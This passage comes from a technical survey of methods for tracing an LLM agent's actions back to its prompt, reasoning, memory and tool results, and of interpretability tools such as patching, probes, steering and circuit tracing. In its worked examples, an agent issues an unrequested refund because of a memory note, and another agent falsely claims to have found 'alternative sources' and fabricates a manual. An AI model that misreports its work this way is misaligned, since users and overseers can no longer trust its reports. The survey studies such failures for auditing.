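FlashTrace also came last of the three on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several passages. Its highest-ranked sentences, up to 30% of the text, included all the supporting facts for 75% of the questions, compared with 85% for IFR and 88% for AttnLRP. The test used only 48 questions, so a gap of 10 points is about five questions.

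In most of their tests, Pan and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly. Someone investigating a wrong answer should give more weight to their smaller check on HotpotQA, which did not use that filter. FlashTrace still had better deletion scores than IFR and AttnLRP in that check. They also describe two situations in which FlashTrace does badly. When many words each contribute a little, the credit is spread so thinly that key evidence can drop out of the top ranks. Formatting and connecting words can also receive more credit than their meaning justifies. In such cases, they recommend treating the scores as a rough guide to the region of the prompt that mattered.

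### Hiding or deleting one sentence at a time

*Thought Anchors* describes two methods for finding links between sentences of the reasoning. In attention suppression, the analyst keeps the recorded text fixed, stops all later tokens from attending to one sentence, and measures how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. In the other method, the analyst reads the attention weights without intervening on the model. Bogdan and colleagues found that in some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, many later sentences attend to the same few earlier ones. Those earlier sentences tend to be about planning or doubt rather than calculation.

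Both methods take far less compute than resampling, but their scores had correlations of only about 0.2 with resampling scores, which means each accounts for about 4% of the variance in them. Some of the disagreement is noise, but much of it probably reflects a real difference in what the methods measure, because attention suppression holds the later text fixed and resampling lets the model write it again. Neither can replace resampling, although a sentence that scores high on all three methods is a better candidate for an influential sentence than one that scores high on only one.

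AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues that deletes sentences and rescores the recorded text, describes its result with structural equations, which in causal modelling state what determines each variable. For a generated sentence $y_t$, the equation is

$$\overline{\log P}(y_t) = \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{I}(y_\tau) + \gamma_t + u_t.$$

The left side is the average log-probability of the sentence's tokens. $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if a sentence is present and 0 if the analyst has deleted it, so $\alpha_{s,t}$ is the influence of prompt sentence $s$ and $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the influence of earlier reasoning sentence $\tau$. The constant $\gamma_t$ stands for the sentence's log-probability with nothing before it, and $u_t$ is the residual error.

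By default, the analyst deletes one sentence at a time and adds no penalty for large coefficients, so the equations have exactly as many distinct measurements as unknowns. Each coefficient then equals the ordinary leave-one-out score, averaged over the tokens of the later sentence. Without a penalty, the regression differs from this calculation only if the analyst makes additional deletions. Wei and colleagues added an equal number of deletions of random sentence pairs, which doubled the compute and improved the results by about 1% at most. The small gain is unsurprising because the equation has no term for interactions between sentences.

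To compare methods, they removed the sentences each method ranked highest and measured how far the log-probability of the later sentence fell. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 231 for one 8-billion-parameter model, and the better of two versions of attention suppression scored 196. For another model the scores were 167 and 161, and on logic puzzles the two methods scored almost the same. The test favours AttriCoT a little because it measures the quantity AttriCoT estimates.

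The shortcuts did much worse. When Wei and colleagues blocked attention in only one layer and estimated the rest, the first model's score fell to 107. Asking that model to rank its sentences by importance also gave 107, even with a worked example in the prompt. An agent's account of which sentences it relied on is therefore a poor substitute for deleting them.

The coefficients also show when a model draws on the prompt. The prompt's influence was high in the first sentences, fell as the model built on its own work, and rose again between halfway and four-fifths of the way through. The second peak came later for harder problems. Wei and colleagues suspect that the model has found an answer by then and goes back to the question to check it, but they have not tested this. If they are right, the prompt can strongly influence a late sentence directly, without acting through all the reasoning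 in between.

### Words that work against the answer

CAGE sets negative scores to zero, and FlashTrace's formula never produces any. But prompts often contain text that makes the recorded answer less likely. If the shop's rules say that customers must ask for a refund, that line made the refund the agent issued less likely. The owner would want to know this, because making the rule more prominent might prevent another such refund, but in a graph without negative weights the line looks irrelevant.

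DeltaTrace, the method of Liang and colleagues, keeps the signs. It scores the recorded response $y$ twice, first with the original prompt $x_1$ and then with a version $x_0$ in which a marker for the end of a text replaces the words under study. It then divides the difference among those words:

$$\Delta F = \log p(y \mid x_1) - \log p(y \mid x_0) = \sum_i A_i.$$

The score $A_i$ is positive for a word that supported the response and negative for one that opposed it. Because the scores add up to a measured difference, the analyst can sum them over a sentence or passage.

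Gradients can't reliably estimate the effect of masking a word, because a gradient describes a tiny change and masking a word is a large one. DeltaTrace therefore replaces the gradient of each operation with a slope, the recorded change in the operation's output divided by the recorded change in its input. It multiplies these slopes together, working backwards through the network to the words of the prompt.

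Products need an extra rule because both factors may change. Suppose an attention weight goes from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value it multiplies goes from 1 to 5, where 0.8 and 5 are the values at the original prompt. The output rises from 0.2 to 4, a change of 3.8. The gradient at the original prompt would predict $0.8 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 5 = 6.2$, which is far too much. Of the actual change, 0.8 comes from changing the value alone, 0.6 from changing the weight alone, and 2.4 arises only when both change. DeltaTrace splits the 2.4 equally, so it attributes 2.0 to the value and 1.8 to the weight.

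The results so far are good, though all come from Liang and colleagues' own tests. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace found 88% of the evidence in variable tracking, averaged over four versions of the task, compared with 77% for FlashTrace and 79% for both IFR and AttnLRP. It had the best RISE score on 10 of 13 tasks. Its largest gain over FlashTrace was on competition mathematics, where it scored 0.232 against FlashTrace's 0.349 (lower is better). Its RISE scores were worse than FlashTrace's on the three retrieval tasks that asked about several keys at once, but better on the three that asked for several values of one key. It took about as long as FlashTrace and used slightly less memory. The deletion tests mask words with the same marker that DeltaTrace uses for its comparison, which should help it. The evidence recovery result is stronger because it doesn't depend on that choice.

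DeltaTrace avoids absorption because the recorded reasoning is the same text in both runs, so it receives no credit and can't take any from the prompt. But the scores show only which clause of the prompt mattered, not which reasoning step used it. Liang and colleagues also usually take the whole response as the target. If the response has 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a two-token answer, almost the entire score concerns the reasoning. A clause that the model discussed at length and then dismissed could therefore rank above the one that determined the answer. Targeting only the answer, as they did for variable tracking, avoids this problem.

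### What a fixed text can't show

In the base-16 problem, tracing the answer of 19 bits backwards leads through the decimal calculation to the number 66666 in the question. Tracing a wrong answer from a run that converted the number digit by digit would also lead to 66666. Both traces describe the text accurately, but neither shows why the model chose one method over the other, because the recorded chain doesn't include the alternatives.

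The same limit applies to influence from the prompt. In the two-fact example, the weight of 0.9 between fact A and step 1 means that A did most to make the wording of step 1 likely. The weight of 0.6 between the steps measures how much step 2 depends on the presence of step 1. Multiplying the two weights treats removing A as removing 90% of step 1. Without A, a real model would write a different sentence, which might or might not lead to the same answer. The numbers 0.628 and 0.372 therefore divide up the credit for this text and don't predict how often the answer would change without A or B. AttriCoT's equations have the same gap, because each sentence's probability is on the left side of its own equation, but later equations include only its presence.

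Allowing negative weights can make the path method unstable. When Walker and Ewetz kept the negative scores and skipped the normalisation, values in one example grew out of control and changed sign from step to step until the important prompt sentences disappeared. With deletion as the underlying method, the RISE score on one set of questions worsened from 0.186 to 0.214. Clipping the negative scores gives more stable results, but it can erase real influence. Suppose the note about top ratings makes the agent less likely to write a sentence of doubt, and that sentence makes a refund less likely. Together, these two negative links make a refund more likely, but CAGE removes both of them.

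Scores that add up to a fixed total also hide how pieces of evidence interact. For example, removing two facts together might lower the log-probability of the answer by 6. The invented figures show three ways this can happen.

| | Fall without A | Fall without B | Fall without both | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact helps separately | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 and 3 |
| The answer needs both facts | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 and 3 |
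| Either fact is enough | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 and 3 |

A method that divides the total equally between the two facts gives the same scores in every row, but changing the answer requires removing one fact in the second case and both in the third. Deleting the facts one at a time and then together distinguishes the three cases. With two facts, this takes only three extra runs of the model over the recorded text.

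Standard tests won't reveal most of these gaps. Pan and colleagues, Walker and Ewetz, Liang and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all evaluate their scores by deleting text and measuring the probability of a fixed response. A method can do well on such a test and still wrongly rank the parts of the prompt for someone who plans to edit it and run the model again.

The scores are still useful for deciding what to test. If a trace of the contract answer points to three clauses, the analyst can replace each in turn and let the model reason afresh. Running 100 rollouts for the original and for each of the three altered versions, at about 4,200 tokens per rollout, takes about 1.7 million tokens, compared with about 30 million for resampling every sentence of one chain. This test also measures the total effect of each clause, though it will miss any clause that the trace ranked too low.

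## Looking inside the model: which interpretability methods transfer

Tracing the text can link the refund to the note about top ratings, but it doesn't show how the network processed the note. The model may have treated the note as a rule to follow, or the note may only have triggered a habit learned in training. To tell these apart, an analyst has to measure or change the numbers inside the network while it runs. This approach, called mechanistic interpretability, requires access to the model's weights. Most of its successes come from short prompts with single-token answers, and agents rarely produce such simple outputs.

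### Five methods on a one-token task

Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a language model predicts "Paris". With "Colosseum" in place of "Eiffel Tower", it predicts "Rome". Activation patching uses such a pair to find where in the network the difference lies. The analyst runs the model on the original prompt $x$ and saves its internal values. The analyst then runs it on the changed prompt $\tilde x$, overwrites one value $a$ (say, the output of one attention head at one position) with the saved one, and measures how far the original answer recovers:

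$$\text{recovery}(a) = P\big(\text{Paris} \mid \tilde x,\; a \leftarrow a(x)\big) - P\big(\text{Paris} \mid \tilde x\big).$$

If overwriting one head raises the probability of "Paris" from 2% to 60%, that head carries much of the information about which building it is. This increase is an indirect effect, as in mediation analysis, with a model component as the intermediate step. Path patching applies the same idea to the connection between two heads. Both methods need pairs of prompts that differ only in the thing under study, because the saved value carries over any other differences too. When no such pair exists, researchers often add random noise to part of the prompt instead.

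A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the residual stream vector $h$ at one layer and position and computes $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$, the probability that some property holds, for example that a building named in the text is in France. It works if the property corresponds to a single direction $w$ and new vectors resemble the ones it was trained on. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in $h$, but not that the model uses it.

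Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's output by adding a multiple of it to the activation vector while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha \hat v$. An "in France" direction passes this test if adding it makes "Paris" more likely in a prompt about the Colosseum. The method assumes that the direction means the same thing in the new prompt as in the one it came from.

Anyone who trains a probe has to know in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of candidates by itself. Its training task is to rebuild each vector from a handful of features:

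$$f = \operatorname{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad h \approx W_d f + b_d.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so each vector becomes a short list of active features, such as one for landmarks and one for French place names. The list can only contain features that were common in the training text. The usual motivation, given in the textbook chapter *Mechanistic Interpretability for LLM Agents* (2026), is that individual neurons are poor units of interpretation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) disagree in *ADAG*, where they work with neurons directly and cite earlier results in which neuron circuits were about as compact as those built from autoencoder features.

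Circuit tracing connects features into a feature attribution graph. It usually starts by replacing each feed-forward network with a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that learns to reproduce the network's output from its input through a few active features. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each layer and position, and the scores of the likeliest next tokens. The weight of an edge from feature $s$ to node $t$ is

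$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the feature's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ its effect on $t$ per unit of activation. A standard example asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph leads from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and from those, together with features for "capital", to "Austin". Suppose that a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on the score for "Austin". It then adds 2 to that score, which multiplies the odds of "Austin" against any other word by $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

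The arithmetic is this simple only because the method treats the network as linear around one prompt. The version that Arora and colleagues use also takes each head's attention pattern as given. The graph can therefore show that information moved from the memory note to the refund call, but not why a head attended to that note rather than to something else in the history. For an agent with dozens of notes and tool results in its context, that selection may be most of what needs explaining.

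### One graph, one token

The graph starts from the scores for the next token at one position. Everything earlier counts as input, including words the model wrote. A graph for the token that names the refund tool would lead back through the features to the words "a refund is the best course" in the reasoning and end there.

To continue, the analyst has to build another graph for each of those words and join the graphs where the output of one is an input of the next. The average chain in *Thought Anchors* has 4,208 tokens, so a complete account would take up to 4,208 graphs. Even with enough computing time to build them all, the account would have gaps. An earlier graph explains why a word had a high score, but not why sampling picked it over a runner-up with nearly the same score. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) keeps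 only the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. If 80% survived at every join, ten joins would preserve about 11%. The graphs also can't trace the origin of a tool result, because a search engine or an order system produced it outside the network.

Skipping most tokens reduces the compute and memory that tracing needs. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, trace only a few tokens per sentence. They choose tokens that the model was uncertain about and that, if replaced, change both the rest of the sentence and the model's later predictions. This cuts the number of traced tokens by 62 to 69% and peak memory by about half. When they traced every token on an 80 GB GPU, they ran out of memory on two of their four datasets.

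Their sentence graphs are still separate, however. Shen and colleagues compress each graph into a vector and connect the vectors by sentence order and similarity, so an edge between two sentences doesn't mean that one influenced the other. The text attribution graphs in the previous section do estimate this influence, but they contain nothing from inside the network.

### A web agent that invents buttons

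Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, applied patching, probes, steering and an autoencoder to the same agent failure, so the methods can be compared. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, as an agent on live websites, using tasks from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a summary of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of the actions the page allowed. The model had to write one short sentence of thought and then copy an action from the list. An action that wasn't on the list counted as a hallucination. In 300 episodes, the agent produced 2,071 actions, of which 32.6% were hallucinated.

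In one episode, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of CarMax, a car dealer. It tried to type into a search field that didn't exist, although it could have clicked a link named "Shop". This episode fits the most common pattern, in which the model was trying to search, explore or find something and named a nonexistent element that suited that aim. Under a strict reading of the definition, a slip in copying a long element name is also a hallucination. Such slips probably have a different cause, and a method that looks for one mechanism will do worse on data that mixes the two kinds of error.

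Aghzal and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the model was about to write. This method takes the step that turns the model's final vectors into word scores and applies it to the vectors of earlier layers. From layer 21 onwards, the top words for hallucinated actions settled on ones such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", while those for valid actions settled on words from the page. At layer 24, the top word for hallucinated actions was often the Chinese word for "search", and the English word followed later. The model seems to have represented the general idea of a search field before a particular name for it, which fits a planning error better than a copying error.

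#### Changing heads and layers

Aghzal and colleagues then searched for the model components responsible for the errors by adding noise to one attention head at a time and multiplying the output of one feed-forward layer at a time by ten. Most of these changes had little effect. Some turned valid actions into invalid ones, but the invalid actions looked nothing like the natural errors. For instance, amplifying layer 15 produced a broken string of letters and zeros, whereas a natural hallucination reads like a sensible label for a search field.

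Changing many components together worked slightly better. The best of more than 40 combinations tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output of layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Valid actions are twice as common as hallucinated ones, so out of 1,000 actions this combination fixes only about 29 and breaks about 16. Amplifying the heads of layer 27 as well broke 27.6% of the valid actions.

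Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread over many components. That may be right, but tripling a head's output is a crude test because it amplifies whatever the head was already passing on, including any wrong information.

#### Patching the prompt

The patching experiment used the cases in which the model wrote "Search", added noise to one part of the prompt and measured the probability of that word. Noise on the action list reduced it to 0.33, while noise on the task description or on the text just before the element's name left it near 0.67. Restoring the clean vector at layer 27 then raised the probability by 0.36 when the noise was on the action list, and by less than 0.02 when it was on either of the other two parts.

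The recovery of 0.36 is weak evidence about where in the network the decision arises, because layer 27 is the last layer and the restored vector appears to be the one from which the model predicts the word. Restoring it brings back the clean output almost automatically, so the recovery mainly measures how much damage the noise did. The results for attention and feed-forward outputs are more informative. The best single attention output recovered 0.075 and the best feed-forward output 0.067, each about a fifth of the loss.

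Knowing that the action list matters also doesn't show which property of it led to "Search". The cause could be the list's length, a misleading entry or the lack of an obvious next step. In the Eiffel Tower example, the cause is a name, and swapping the name gives a predictable result. An analyst could learn more about the web agent without examining the network's internals, by shortening the list, renaming "Shop" or adding a real search field, and then rerunning the step.

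The run's history causes a further complication. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element, so the element's name was also in the record of previous actions. Noise on the action list left the choice unchanged in those steps because the model could recover the name from that record, much as the refund agent's reasoning could stand in for the deleted memory note.

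#### Building a matched pair

Patching between a valid and a hallucinated run would need two nearly identical prompts, but the actions in real runs come from different pages, tasks and histories. Aghzal and colleagues tried to construct pairs by deleting the action the model had correctly chosen and running the step again. The model hallucinated in only 38% of cases and chose another valid action in the rest.

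The pairs also diverged quickly. One step later, the two runs chose the same action only 28% of the time, and the pages they had reached shared about half of their words. An analyst would learn very little from swapping internal values between runs on different pages. The analyst could still use the 38% for patching within the first step, where both runs have the same task, page and history, but they would over-represent pages with few good alternatives.

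#### Predicting and correcting the error

Probes did much better. Aghzal and colleagues trained one for every layer, at three positions: the end of the prompt, the start of the element field, and the start of the element's name. No episode appeared in both the training and test sets. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe at layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.80, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen hallucinated action higher than a randomly chosen valid one 80% of the time.

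They take this as evidence that the model has already committed to the error. A simpler explanation is that the vector reflects how difficult the page is. If pages without a search field produce more hallucinations, a probe could detect such pages without detecting any decision. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only features of the page, such as the length of the list and whether there is a search field, would help separate the two explanations. Something similar may explain the results at later positions, where the signal was strong from the first layer onwards. By then the model had written whether it would click or type, and that alone may predict hallucination well.

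Steering shows that the probe's direction affects the output. Aghzal and colleagues reversed the direction to point towards valid actions and added it at layer 17, just as the model began to name an element. They also tested the same direction after changing the action list from JSON to a numbered list.

| Steering strength $\alpha$ | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated actions fixed | 43.9% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 48.8% | 0% |
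| Valid actions broken | 0% | 3.1% | 7.0% | 30.2% | 96.9% |
| Fixed with the numbered list | 19.4% | 41.9% | 58.1% | not reported | not reported |

At a strength of 40, steering would fix about 278 of 1,000 actions and spoil about 47, a far better ratio than changing heads and layers gives. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 41 hallucinated actions, so the margin of error on the 85% fix rate is roughly ten points either way. The result also comes from the best of six combinations of position and layer. An action counts as "fixed" if it appears on the list, whether or not it helped with the task.

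With the numbered list, the share of fixed actions fell from 85% to 58%, while the share of broken ones stayed at 7%. Aghzal and colleagues stress the loss, which shows that the direction depends partly on the format. The remaining effect is just as informative, because a direction that encoded only the format would have stopped working. Engineers therefore have reason to retest a probe or steering direction after every change to the prompt template.

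#### An autoencoder with nothing to say about agents

Finally, Aghzal and colleagues used an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the same model. It has 131,072 features, about 64 of which are active at a time. Aghzal and colleagues compared how active each feature was in hallucinated and valid cases and examined the ten with the largest differences. Most of these promoted words unrelated to the error. They suggest that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text misses the concepts an agent needs, such as keeping track of a goal or committing to a strategy.

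Their test can't separate this explanation from a poor choice of layer. They applied the autoencoder at layer 27 because patching had peaked there, but a peak at that layer was almost guaranteed, and the probes and steering worked best around layers 17 and 18. They also labelled each feature using only the words it promotes. Arora and colleagues show that such labels can miss what a unit does, because it often influences words much later in the text. An autoencoder at layer 17 or 18, ideally one trained on agent transcripts, would be a fairer test.

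### Three assumptions that fail

Patching and circuit tracing depend on two of the assumptions that Aghzal and colleagues find broken: localizability, meaning that a few components and input positions account for the behaviour, and stationarity, meaning that there is a stable baseline to compare with. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, an earlier position paper by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues based on the same experiments, adds a third assumption, the closed system, in which everything that determines the outcome lies inside the model.

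The evidence that behaviour can't be localized is mixed. No small set of attention heads controlled the error, but adding one vector at one layer and one position removed most of it. Many components may contribute to the decision, but their combined result passes through a place where an analyst can change it. This makes it possible to correct the behaviour but not to explain it, because nobody knows which parts of the prompt or the network produced the vector's value.

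The lack of a stable baseline matters more as the run gets longer. Within one step, an analyst can change a single entry and hold everything else fixed, but after the next action the page, the history and often the plan have changed. If the error began several steps before the visible failure, an analyst who patches the step that failed is examining the wrong computation.

Better interpretability tools can't fix the closed-system assumption, because the outcome of an agent's action also depends on things outside the network. A click that worked before can fail because the website has changed, even if every number in the network is the same. In the refund run, an internal explanation can account for the tool call, but it can't show whether 60 euros left the account.

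The study covers one small model and one type of error. Its agent wrote a single sentence of thought per step, so the results may not hold for a model that reasons for thousands of tokens. Aghzal and colleagues argue that robots, coding agents and tool-calling agents raise the same difficulties, but they rely on other researchers' studies of behaviour rather than internal measurements. They answer the objection that behavioural tests are sufficient by arguing that such tests can miss rare failures and can't show why a failure occurs. This is a reason to want internal explanations, but it doesn't improve the current methods for producing them.

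### Where the methods still work

Patching can work in the middle of a chain of thought if the experimenter designs problems for it. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, gave four models logic puzzles in a strict symbolic format, with letters for facts and numbered rules. The models predicted most tokens with high confidence, because these were punctuation or followed directly from earlier text. Their confidence tended to be low at three kinds of choice: which fact to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply. For each kind, Nguyen and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that had the same structure but differed in one fact or rule, so that a different token was correct in each.

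With such pairs, patching showed a clear split between heads in earlier layers, which picked up the facts and rules, and heads in later layers, which made the choices. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, restoring a single head raised the probability of the original rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. Switching off the heads that patching had ranked highest, about 3% of the total, reduced the accuracy of individual reasoning steps almost to zero, much further than switching off random heads did. Phi-4's accuracy on ProntoQA, a logic test with two possible answers, fell to 44.6%, no better than guessing.

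These heads aren't exclusively for logic, since removing all of them also hurt performance on general knowledge questions more than removing random heads did. The puzzles are artificial, and the study leaves out the feed-forward layers. Even so, it shows that multi-step text doesn't rule out localised mechanisms. Both this model and the web agent had to choose an item from a list, but patching found specialised heads in the puzzle study, where the experimenters could change one item at a time. The web agent's mechanism may be more diffuse, or its messy prompts may have kept patching from finding a localised one.

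A graph for one token can also explain much more than that token when the model makes its decision at a known point. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt in which a hurried user has five pills left over and cannot remember which to take next. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds with harmful advice. They traced circuits from the last token before the reply in more than 150 variants of the prompt, and grouped neurons with similar inputs and outputs into 20 clusters. They then silenced a cluster or doubled its activity and sampled 50 replies.

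Without any change, 28% of the replies gave harmful advice. One cluster responded to the word "pills" and normally made the model more cautious. Silencing it raised the share of harmful replies to 88%. Another cluster responded to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint about earlier "ridiculous advice", and doubling it raised the share to 90%. Some of the effect may reflect general damage to the model, since 21% of the replies were incoherent after the silencing and 13% after the doubling, compared with 5% or less before.

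ADAG also automates deciding what each group of units does, the part of circuit tracing that takes the most human time. One language model writes a description of a cluster, and another uses only that description to predict which input words activate the cluster and which output words it promotes. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. On the circuit for the capital of Texas, machine descriptions scored about the same as an expert's for inputs (0.77 and 0.78) and higher for outputs (0.81 and 0.65). Silencing the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, consistent with its label.

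A good description of a cluster can still mislead about its effect on a whole reply. One cluster in the pills study was labelled "medication safety deflection", and across the prompt variants, replies tended to be less harmful when it contributed more. Both the label and this trend suggested that silencing the cluster would make the advice worse, but harmful replies disappeared completely when it was silenced. Anyone who uses such a label to explain an agent's action should first switch the cluster off and check how the agent's behaviour changes.

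Zhao and colleagues used the shape of the graphs, without having to interpret every node. They replaced the feed-forward networks of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders, built a graph for each reasoning step and summarised it in statistics such as the number of active features and the density of connections. A classifier then used these statistics to predict whether the step was correct. The table shows AUC values, where 0.5 is chance.

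| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Probe on the step's average vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The graphs contain information that these simpler methods missed, although a better probe might close part of the gap. The classifier is still far from usable on ordinary word problems. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in GSM8K, it had to flag 80% of the correct ones. It also transferred poorly, for example scoring 0.57 when trained on arithmetic and tested on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as too computationally intensive for routine checking. They left out reasoning models because search and backtracking would make single steps harder to study.

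In one case, their graph led to a fix for an arithmetic error. Asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. The graph contained a very active feature for multiplication in the last layer. Setting that feature to zero made the model add 7 first and reach the correct answer, 147. But a last-layer feature is so near the output that suppressing it is almost the same as blocking the multiplication directly. Why the model multiplied too early remains unexplained.

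Shen and colleagues apply circuit tracing to a question closer to an auditor's, which is whether a chain of thought matches the computation behind it. Their detector compares the compressed sentence graphs with vectors that represent the sentences, and treats a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Its accuracy was 69 to 78% on four sets of questions, compared with 53 to 74% for a language model that judged the text using a scoring guide. But the labels came from people looking for visible signs in the text, such as a justification made up after the answer, so the detector learned to agree with those people. These labels can't be used to test whether it can find an influence that leaves no trace in the text, such as the name on a résumé.

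For the refund run, these results suggest looking inside the network only after resampling has found where the model makes the decision. At the tool call, the note's direct effect was only two percentage points, so patching there has very little effect to attribute to individual heads and layers. The effect is probably much larger earlier, at the sentence where the model first turns towards a refund. The analyst can write a neutral note of the same length, keep everything else up to that sentence unchanged, and patch at the first token where the model favours different words under the two notes. None of the studies above applies this method to an agent.

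| Method | What it assumes | What breaks in an agent run | Best current evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Two prompts that differ in one respect | Runs diverge after a step, and the history may hold a second copy of the same information | Nguyen and colleagues: switching off the 3% of heads ranked highest by patching ends correct reasoning on synthetic logic puzzles |
| Circuit tracing | One prediction, with attention taken as given | The graph stops at words the model wrote earlier and at tool results | Arora and colleagues: changing clusters traced from one token raises harmful advice from 28% to about 90% |
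| Sparse autoencoder | The training text contains the relevant concepts | Goals and strategies may have no feature of their own | Aghzal and colleagues: no useful features, at one layer; for the related transcoders, Zhao and colleagues repaired single arithmetic errors |
| Linear probe | One direction with a stable meaning | The direction depends on the prompt format, and the probe may detect difficult pages instead of decisions | Aghzal and colleagues: AUC of 0.80 before the model writes anything |
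| Steering | The direction has the same effect in new prompts | A third of the effect disappears when the list format changes | Aghzal and colleagues: 85% of hallucinated actions fixed, 7% of valid ones broken |

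## Tracing an agent's action to messages, memories and tool results

In the refund run, only six entries come before the refund, so a reader can guess that the note about top ratings matters. For a run with a hundred entries, the reader needs a method that ranks them. The methods in this section score history units by how much each changes the probability of the agent's action, or its result. Several require only a model that returns the probability of a given text.

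### Replaying the run one unit at a time

Qian and colleagues take a finished run and reveal it to the model again, one unit at a time. After each unit, they compute how probable the recorded action would be if the model had to act at that moment. With $C_1, \ldots, C_n$ for the units before the action $a$,

$$\psi_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1} \quad (i \ge 2).$$

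The difference $g_i$ is the prefix gain of unit $i$. A large gain means that the action became much more likely when that unit arrived. The gains add up to $\psi_n - \psi_1$, the whole rise after the first unit. (*TRACE* (2026) uses differences between successive prefixes in much the same way to give each tool call credit during training.)

The table uses invented numbers to apply this to the refund run. The probability of the exact call is the probability that the model names the refund tool, times the probability that it then fills in the right order number and amount. Before the order record arrives, the model doesn't know the price, so it would get these details right only 2% of the time, compared with 99% afterwards.

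| Unit revealed | Refund tool named | Prefix gain | Exact call | Prefix gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's rules and customer's question | 1% | – | 0.02% | – |
| Request for notes | 1% | 0 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Note about top ratings | 20% | 3.00 | 0.4% | 3.00 |
| Request for order status | 20% | 0 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Order record | 24% | 0.18 | 23.8% | 4.08 |
| Reasoning | 98% | 1.41 | 97.0% | 1.41 |

The note ranks first if the target is the choice of the refund tool, but the order record ranks first if the target is the exact call, because it supplied the 60 euros. An analyst who wants to know why the agent gave a refund at all should therefore score the tool's name without the amount.

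Prefix gain measures the note's effect before the model has written the reasoning that repeats the note's conclusion. Leave-one-out gives the note a score of only 0.02 because it removes the note but keeps that reasoning.

Qian and colleagues then look for the sentences that matter inside the highest-ranked units. For a sentence $s$ in unit $C_i$, they add two scores:

$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p(a \mid C_{\le i}) - \log p(a \mid C_{\le i} \setminus s), \qquad \text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C_{\le i}).$$

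Here $C_{\le i}$ is the history up to and including that unit, so later paraphrases can't hide the sentence's effect. Drop measures whether the sentence is necessary, and Hold measures whether it is sufficient by itself. Suppose the note has a second sentence and the target is again the choice of the refund tool, which has a probability of 20% after the full note.

| Sentence in the note | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Drop | Hold | Sum |
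|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with late parcels gave top ratings after a refund. | 1.2% | 0.2% | 2.81 | −4.61 | −1.79 |
| Ratings close at the end of each month. | 19% | 0.001% | 0.05 | −9.90 | −9.85 |

Hold is usually negative because one sentence rarely supports an action as well as the whole history does. Only the ranking of the sums matters, but Hold can dominate that ranking. In this example, the two sentences differ by 5.3 on Hold and by 2.8 on Drop. A sentence on its own comes without the tool definitions, so part of the Hold score may reflect how easily a tool call follows that kind of text. Reporting the two scores separately is safer.

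Prefix gain shares a weakness with forced answering. It measures whether the model would act immediately, but many agents look things up and reason first. In the earlier total-effect example, 60 of 100 fresh continuations after the note ended in a refund, but here the probability of naming the refund tool immediately is only 20%. A unit that starts a plan can therefore get too little credit, and the unit that completes it can get too much. Sampling full continuations from each prefix would avoid this, but 100 continuations from each of six prefixes would require 600 agent runs with simulated tools, compared with six scoring passes.

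The evidence for the procedure is thin. Qian and colleagues tested it on eight trajectories. They designed seven themselves and took the eighth from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both produced the runs and scored them, so at least the probabilities come from the model that acted.

Two cases show how the method can help explain an agent's errors. In one, an agent failed to find a report, claimed to have found "alternative sources" and wrote a training manual anyway. The user's prompt, which described the report's findings, had the highest prefix gain, which suggests that the agent invented the manual from the prompt. In the other, the agent wrongly answered "Belarus" to a question about a library catalogue. The top-ranked unit was its first search result, which listed an article on Belarusian history, although the agent had written several times that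 it hadn't found the answer.

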